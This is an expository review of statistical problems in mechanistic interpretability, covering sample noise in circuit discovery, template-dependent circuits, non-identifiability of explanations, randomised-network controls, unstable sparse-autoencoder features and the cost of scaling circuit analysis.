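1. Score every connection on each prompt, either by exact patching or with a gradient estimate such as EAP.
2. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
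3. Keep the connections with the largest averages.

A circuit found by averaging over a set of prompts is an estimate from a sample. A second set of prompts would give slightly different averages and sometimes a very different circuit.

### How selection magnifies noise

Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.1, which is accurate enough to show that both connections matter. But the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, nearly three times the true difference of 0.05. If the two effects vary independently of each other, the weaker connection comes out ahead about 36% of the time. To get the order right 95% of the time, the researcher needs about 2,200 prompts:

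prompts needed = 2 × (1.645 × standard deviation / true difference)²

If the circuit can include only one of these connections, a small error in an average determines which one is included. Errors are less common when the two connections' effects rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9 between the effects, the error rate at 100 prompts falls to 13%, and about 220 prompts are enough.

Real searches have many connections near the cut-off. For example, a circuit of 30 connections might contain 20 clear choices and ten drawn from a group of 20 with nearly equal scores. Circuits found from two different samples would share the 20 clear choices and, on average, five of the others. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in at least one circuit, would be 25/35, or about 0.71, even though every strong connection is stable. Many searches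 also delete connections that no longer lead anywhere, so losing one borderline connection can remove others.

### Redrawing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation on the indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions.

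They first scored connections exactly in GPT-2 small on the IOI and greater-than tasks. The coefficient of variation across prompts, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean, was often about 0.5. For EAP scores, it was often above 1. The number of prompts needed grows with the square of this coefficient, so doubling the coefficient quadruples the number. In the example above, a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce the number of prompts needed from about 2,200 to 540.

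Méloux and colleagues describe EAP's scores as having a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. This ratio applies to a single prompt, and averaging over 100 independent prompts makes it ten times higher. Exact scores also vary between prompts because a connection can matter more on some prompts than on others. This variation is real, not measurement error, so better estimates can remove only the variation that EAP adds.

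To test how much whole circuits vary with the sample of prompts, researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the EAP-IG search on each. The average overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. Two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections at the first level of overlap and 89% at the second.

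The two averages cover different experiments, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The agreement results also raise the bootstrap average, partly because the search in GPT-2 small returned the same single connection every time, which gives a perfect but uninformative score of 1.00. The table compares the five settings in both averages. The middle column is for newly generated datasets.

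| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap is now even wider, but this probably doesn't mean wording matters less than sampling. A bootstrap simulates drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Since they aren't, the datasets probably differed in size or content.

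On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrapped circuits also had a higher error rate, giving a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues take the high error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But in their comparison of settings, a circuit from a single run with the same method already had an error rate of 65%, so resampling can't be the main cause of the high error.

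Some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that never worked well, but better circuits were unstable too. The Llama circuits for greater-than disagreed with the full model on only 21% of prompts in the bootstrap, yet their overlap was still 0.42 or less. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could mean that there were several competing circuits, or only that a few borderline connections were included or left out together.

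### Changing the method or the noise

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied how they searched for circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they compared the circuits from seven combinations of gradient estimate, averaging method and replacement value with the median circuit of the set. The lowest overlap on greater-than was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three. On IOI, the lowest was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared one.

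These overlap scores partly reflect differences in circuit size. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36 with a circuit of 28. In the other Llama model, one method's IOI circuit had 448 connections and an overlap of 0.016 with a median circuit of seven. That is the highest possible score for circuits of these sizes (7 / 448), so the larger circuit must contain all seven connections. A researcher who saw only the Jaccard index would think the two methods had found unrelated circuits.

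Results also agree to some extent when everything varies at once. Across 330 searches for the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, only 464 of 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit. The most common one, from the second-to-last MLP layer to the output, was in 92% of the circuits, and 94 connections were in at least 30%. The searches seem to find a fairly stable core of connections, plus others that vary, rather than selecting connections at random.

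In another experiment, the researchers corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, and repeated the circuit search at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. A plausible reason is that very weak noise hardly changes the input and very strong noise destroys the word every time, while noise in between can do either, depending on the random draw. Two studies that both report "Gaussian noise" can therefore find different circuits if they used different amplitudes.

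Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they tested circuits only from EAP and its relatives, computed exact scores only in GPT-2 small, and used three tasks that follow simple rules. Their overlap measure also gives a trivial connection as much weight as an essential one, so it could hide a stable core of essential connections. They showed that this kind of search is unstable on these tasks, and that a single run is weak evidence about any borderline connection.

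### A steadier way to score connections

Some of the variation comes from how EAP-IG averages gradients. It weights every step between the corrupted and clean prompts equally, even if the activation barely changes in some steps and jumps in others.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

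- EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient
- CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step × gradient at that step)

This example adapts one from their proof. Two connections feed an output that adds their effects, and the input changes in three steps.

| Connection | Changes in activation | Gradients | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
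| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the change in connection A happened while the output was insensitive to it. EAP-IG still counts that change, so it ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, which are common in real models.

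CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, and the circuits from each pair of samples were compared. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful, so the gain is in repeatability. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five usual for EAP-IG, and CEAP's advantage could be different with fewer steps.

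### Different templates, different circuits

CEAP doesn't make a circuit hold for other wordings of a prompt. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts built from many sentence templates. The templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups.

The templates may explain the difference between the two groups. Some pairs of prompts are like "The key from the cabinets" and "The keys from the cabinets", where the noun that changes comes early. Attention heads have to carry its number to the final position, where the model predicts the verb. Other pairs are like "The keys that the cabinet" and "The keys that the cabinets", where the noun that changes is already at the final position. The model doesn't need to move the information, so we would expect patching to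 find different connections. If this is right, the two groups involve different tasks that grammar books put under one name.

A circuit from one kind of sentence can fail completely on another. A circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one found on "The teachers the parent" had an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in total probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. The circuit from the first prompt favoured the wrong form by 0.22. Wu and colleagues say that this circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction, but a circuit that did nothing could also favour the wrong form, because the test holds everything outside the circuit at its state on the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form.

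They also tested whether models trained with mostly zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. On two Python-completion tasks, increasing the number of zeros raised the overlap between templates. On choosing what follows "else" or "elif", for example, it rose from 0.36 to 0.45, compared with 0.42 in an ordinary model. But the overlap between unrelated tasks also rose, so the templates may have overlapped more only because the models had fewer parts to use.

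Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their evidence doesn't go that far, since countless templates could share a few circuits, and their agreement templates fell into only two broad groups. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a circuit will work on an untested template.

### Why paraphrasing looks mild in one study and severe in the other

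The two studies examined different effects of wording. Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If a dataset has a similar mix of sentence types before and after paraphrasing, the averages will also be similar, even if each type uses its own connections.

Circuit size probably matters too. Most of the circuits in the first study had fewer than 35 connections, so they included only the strongest, which different wordings may share. Those in the second had hundreds or thousands, many of them weak. The tasks also differed. The near-zero overlaps came from subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. They don't describe how they made their paraphrases, so it is unclear whether any changed the sentence as much as switching from one agreement template to another.

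A third study, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), measured how much circuits differ when the wording stays the same. It used 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 prompts each for finding a circuit. Some variants changed the wording, and others changed the difficulty or the kind of names. The models were GPT-2 small and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections.

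Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, compared with an expected 0.026 for random sets of the same size. Across 136 pairs of different variants, the median overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on how well the circuits worked on each other's prompts. So changing the variant usually lowered the overlap only slightly below what a fresh sample would give. The 0.58 baseline is rather low because the halves contained fewer prompts than the full variants, but it shows why an overlap of 0.5 between two wordings means little on its own.

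### When a faithful circuit contains two mechanisms

Overlap also doesn't show whether one circuit can replace another. Rai and colleagues tested this by running each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked about as well as the one it replaced. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

The largest gaps between versions of a prompt are convincing. One task gives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a box contains. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last item, compared with 0.93 for the circuit for those questions. On indirect object identification (IOI), circuits for prompts with names failed on prompts with labels such as "Person X", and vice versa, in all three models.

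Other failures are less certain. The researchers counted a gap as a failure if it exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts, but they kept the circuits fixed when resampling. A new sample of discovery prompts could have produced different circuits and larger variation. The score also keeps rising when a circuit overshoots the full model. In one of the seven pairs, a borrowed circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 counted as a failure because the variant's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model.

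A standard search can hide such differences by combining the mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues ran one on an equal mix of addition problems and box questions in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a single circuit for both.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

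Neither task's circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The model has about a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them is easily large enough to contain two mechanisms. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on box questions, so a mixed circuit can't always do both tasks. A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether a dataset contained more than one mechanism.

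One method groups the prompts before averaging. It scores every connection on each prompt, records which connections account for 99% of the total score, and clusters prompts with similar patterns. An ordinary search then finds one circuit for each cluster. On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no task labels.

Within a single task, the results were weaker. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the variants, but the clusters' circuits showed a clear matching difference in behaviour in only four. Random groups showed a boundary in two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to supply the number of clusters, because the automatic rule typically chose ten for datasets with two or three variants. Clustering is therefore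 useful for generating hypotheses about hidden mechanisms, but those hypotheses need a separate test.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

As with the single-prompt percentages that Miller and colleagues calculated, dividing by a number close to zero can produce an extreme score. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by comparing how much the output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts:

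unfaithfulness = |1 − change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output|

Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb form rises by 0.01 in probability and the circuit's rises by 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, which seems very high, but the two rises differ by only 0.20. If the full model's preference had risen by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.30, the difference would be the same but the unfaithfulness would be 0.4.

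On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections, but about 80 for a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values usually occurred when the full model's change was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a reason to divide the average change in the circuit by the average change in the model.

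They call this variation "largely benign", which is mostly fair. They also found that when the full model's change was small, its effect was spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of it. The score exaggerates the problem on those prompts, but the circuit does miss more of what the model is doing.

### Random controls are noisy too

Researchers who ablate a circuit usually compare the damage with what happens when they ablate randomly chosen heads. Those random heads are also a sample, and many studies draw only one set.

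*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested attention heads that copy repeated sequences of random tokens. Pythia 1B predicted the right token 4.05% of the time. Ablating the 11 heads that attended most selectively to the token to be copied reduced its accuracy to 0%. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads in each of those layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05%.

Eight more random draws gave very different results. The table shows accuracy after ablation for all three models tested, including OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

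| Model | No ablation | First random draw | Mean of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The first draw was typical in OLMo and OLMoE but higher than the other eight in Pythia. Xu checked whether a particular head or an attention sink explained the jump and found no consistent cause. A researcher who saw only that draw might have concluded that these layers normally suppress copying. The lowest draw left accuracy at 0.65%, which on its own could have suggested that the 11 chosen heads were hardly more important than random ones.

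## When several explanations fit the same evidence

Collecting more prompts can show which of two connections has the larger average effect, but it can't show which of several incompatible explanations is correct when they all predict the same results. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the data.

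*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with an OR structure. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network's output is 1 if either part is 1. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps a proposed circuit and sets everything outside it to 0.

| Kept | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
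| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the full network perfectly on ordinary inputs, so testing more such inputs can't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are the same size and play identical roles. However, forcing each part to 1 while the input is 0 rules out both of the small circuits. It is obvious which experiment to run in this network, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidates.

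### The argument and the replies

The general worry is a short argument:

1. An explanation counts as good if it passes the field's tests, such as faithfulness.
2. Several incompatible explanations pass those tests.
3. So passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

Some researchers reply that the explanations are compatible, because different circuits can be partial views of one mechanism. Others think an explanation can pass the current tests without being good, so they want stricter tests or a narrower range of allowed explanations. Pragmatists accept the whole argument but think an explanation can be useful without being unique.

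### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The best evidence that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests comes from networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

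The circuit-first search tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by splitting the neuron's activations into "low" and "high", keeping only labels that were consistent from layer to layer. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, about 45,500 in total.

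The algorithm-first search started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Each match was tested by giving those neurons the values they take on another input, making the same swap in the algorithm, and comparing the two outputs. The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. The search found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

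Another of their XOR networks shows how the same neuron can get different labels. A neuron in its first layer is most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are. If activations above −0.003 count as "on", the neuron computes "not both", but if the threshold is 0.321, it computes "neither". Either label can be part of a valid account of the whole circuit.

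These counts probably overstate the problem. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, and a network with two binary inputs has so few distinct activations that many labels will fit. But the two algorithms with perfect scores do conflict, because they describe the network as taking different steps. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. This suggests that networks with less spare capacity have fewer rival explanations.

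### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Researchers can't search a language model completely, but they can look for other explanations that fit the same evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several circuits for the same task that were all faithful, sparse and complete but shared very few connections.

Makou and colleagues give the best evidence that such circuits can still share a mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, running the search three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets. The sets differed in how common their tokens were. Connections found with one set also helped on the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers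 also trained small transformers to use two separate rules. The same tests correctly distinguished the rules, so they could detect a real difference, at least a large one.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) got a very different result on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would describe the same mechanism to a regulator by combining published options for seven choices, including the search method, replacement value and metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. The most common description attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few components in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, descriptions that named only early, middle or late layers disagreed 27% of the time.

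The circuits behaved alike in only about 60% of comparisons, hardly more than chance would predict. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use circuits in an audit, but it is weaker evidence for non-identifiability, which requires several explanations to fit the same evidence. Two circuits that both closely reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour would have to agree with each other, so many of these circuits must have been unfaithful to the model.

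Neurons can also be interchangeable within a single mechanism. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the question covers only the first step. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in the example) on 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

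Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so a single explanation, in which many neurons push the same way, covers every such subset without a second mechanism. For example, if 12 neurons each lower the right answer's lead by 1 and that lead is 3.5, any four of them will reverse it. This explanation also fits the finding that such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

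### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

In an algorithm-first search, the result depends on which kinds of translation between the network and the algorithm the researcher allows. The translation, called an alignment map, converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. DAS, the search method that found the misleading directions in GPT-2 small, allows only linear maps.

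Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
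- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the activation identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from it and then select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but the map might still be impossible to learn from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000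 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

Restricting the map to linear functions gives a test that an untrained network can fail, and it also helps to locate a variable. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps found the intermediate results in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps did almost equally well in every layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if any alignment is allowed, a researcher learns no more from comparing two models' interpretations than from comparing their outputs.

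A linear map can miss anything the model represents nonlinearly, and it is unclear how much that matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but reports no known case of a nonlinear representation playing the role of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, as long as researchers report linearity as an assumption, not a finding. Linear maps also don't prevent every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can blend a direction that carries a noun's number with a neuron that does nothing, much like the misleading diagonal direction in the earlier toy network.

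### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that interpretability tools can produce similar errors. Its example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted this better than chance. Other researchers have found plausible heatmaps from image models with randomised weights, and apparently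 meaningful features in untrained transformers.

The usual correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations in BERT, but many of the other results need a different remedy. Even random layers pass on information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use that information although the model has learned nothing. The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with results from randomised networks:

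1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomise the weights, apply the same method again and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times and calculate a p-value.

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are just enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

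The table shows what happened to three probing results when the paper compared them with 100 randomised networks.

| Model and target | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of a review | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| BERT, part of speech | Layers do better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
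| Pythia-160M, location of a place | Layers do better | The final layers are clearly better |

In the Pythia test, the randomised networks kept the trained token embeddings. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, so most of what a probe finds in later layers may already be in the input. The sentiment probe's accuracy isn't good evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, but the result doesn't rule that out.

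Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from early in training, and each control tests a different claim. Yavuz shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. So the neurons affected the preference, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

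A comparison with untrained networks would expose the results of Sutter's unrestricted maps as false positives, since the untrained models also score 100%. But if two explanations of a trained model both score higher than they do on randomised networks, the comparison gives no way to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing these false positives a low bar and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

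### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a harder case, because there is usually no known right answer to check them against. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + sum over active features of (strength × direction)

Features often seem to stand for recognisable things, such as percentages or legal citations. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would list all the features a model uses. If there were one correct list, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same features.

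Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

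One feature that didn't recur responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. A researcher using a different seed might never have found it. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a basic unit of the model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. With about 16,000 features per dictionary, a feature recurred in an average of 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

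The average hides a split. About 52% of features came back in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. The size of each group depended on the type of SAE:

| Type (average active features) | Recur in at most 5% of runs | Recur in at least 95% | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (91) | 0.6% | 76% | 86% |
| TopK (32) | 5.3% | 62% | 86% |
| TopK (80) | 11.8% | 50% | 90% |
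| JumpReLU (93) | 3.8% | 60% | 90% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, ReLU penalises their total strength, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The activations are the same in every row, so the instability can't come from GPT-2 alone.

In the main TopK setting, more training data reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. That looks like non-identifiability, though it may partly be a training problem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the SAE's training objective, since different seeds get stuck in different optima. If one dictionary were clearly the best, a better search could find it.

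The subspaces spanned by unstable features vary less between runs than the features themselves. Two SAEs can describe the same subspace with different directions, just as a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

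The effect also appeared in artificial data built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and SAEs recovered these almost every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and the features that SAEs learned for them recurred in only about a quarter of runs. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all of the instability in GPT-2. The real subspace is also much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so "the same subspace" is a fairly loose description.

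Removing unstable features damaged the model's output much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active. Checking whether features recur also helps catch convincing explanations that don't reflect anything the model learned. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred reliably, although automatically written descriptions of the model's features could still score well.

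### When one of several explanations is enough

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Pragmatists take a similar view of explanations in general. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. A circuit or feature that lets researchers predict and change a model's behaviour could likewise be valuable, even if another would have worked as well.

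This reply is convincing as long as the rival explanations agree about the task being studied. In the network with parts A and B, someone who believes that A alone produces the output will correctly predict the answer to every ordinary input. They can also switch the output on by forcing A to 1. But they can't switch it off by ablating A, because B still copies the input. Ablating the circuit thought to produce a dangerous behaviour may fail to remove that behaviour for the same reason, even if the circuit has a high faithfulness score.

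An audit is also a hard case for pragmatism, because if two auditors tell a regulator that a decision was made in different layers, they can't both be right. People who believe that a network runs one true algorithm also need evidence that singles it out. When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the toy network, a researcher who had tested only ordinary inputs would report that A and B may each be enough on their own, so an engineer would know to ablate both.

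## Whether the problem grows with model size

People who say that interpretability gets harder as models grow can mean any of four things. They may mean that larger models take more computation to test, which is the only one of the four claims that is well established. They may also mean that larger models spread a behaviour over more parts, that results on them are less stable, or that the parts researchers find are harder to interpret.

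A fair comparison needs models of different sizes with the same design and training data, tested on a task they can all do. That rules out tasks only large models can do, and the tasks that remain, such as IOI, may be too easy to show what is different about large models.

### The cost of testing

Patching every attention head takes about 20,000 times as much computation in the largest Chinchilla model as in GPT-2 small, on prompts of the same length. Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and GPT-2 small has about 0.12 billion, so each run takes over 500 times as much computation. The Chinchilla model also has 5,120 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, so patching each head separately takes about 36 times as many runs.

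Realistic prompts add to this because they are much longer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prompts from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, average 12,374 tokens, compared with about 16 for an IOI sentence. The study used only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters because of limited computing resources.

Some methods also need extra networks for each model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They note that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters are still rare and that most large models lack public transcoders.

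### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to output the right letter. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% right, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, close to chance. The smaller models also failed on artificial questions that only asked which option matched a given word, so the researchers couldn't repeat the analysis on a smaller Chinchilla.

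They looked for the last part of the circuit, using six topics on which the model does well:

1. They calculated the direct effect of every head and MLP layer on the right letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. This took one run for each of 128 prompts.
2. They kept the 45 components with the largest effects, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers. These supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect.
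3. They patched each of the 45 separately to measure its total effect.
4. They patched all 45 together, copying their activations from one question into a run on another with a different right letter.

The joint patch made the model give the first question's letter most of the time. But when the researchers patched the components separately, the two with the largest direct effects had far smaller total effects. Head 24.18 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because later heads use its output to find the right letter. On questions where the answer was B, nearly all 45 components appeared to hurt performance, and the researchers didn't know why. Total effects varied so much between prompts that the researchers didn't use them to shorten the list. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

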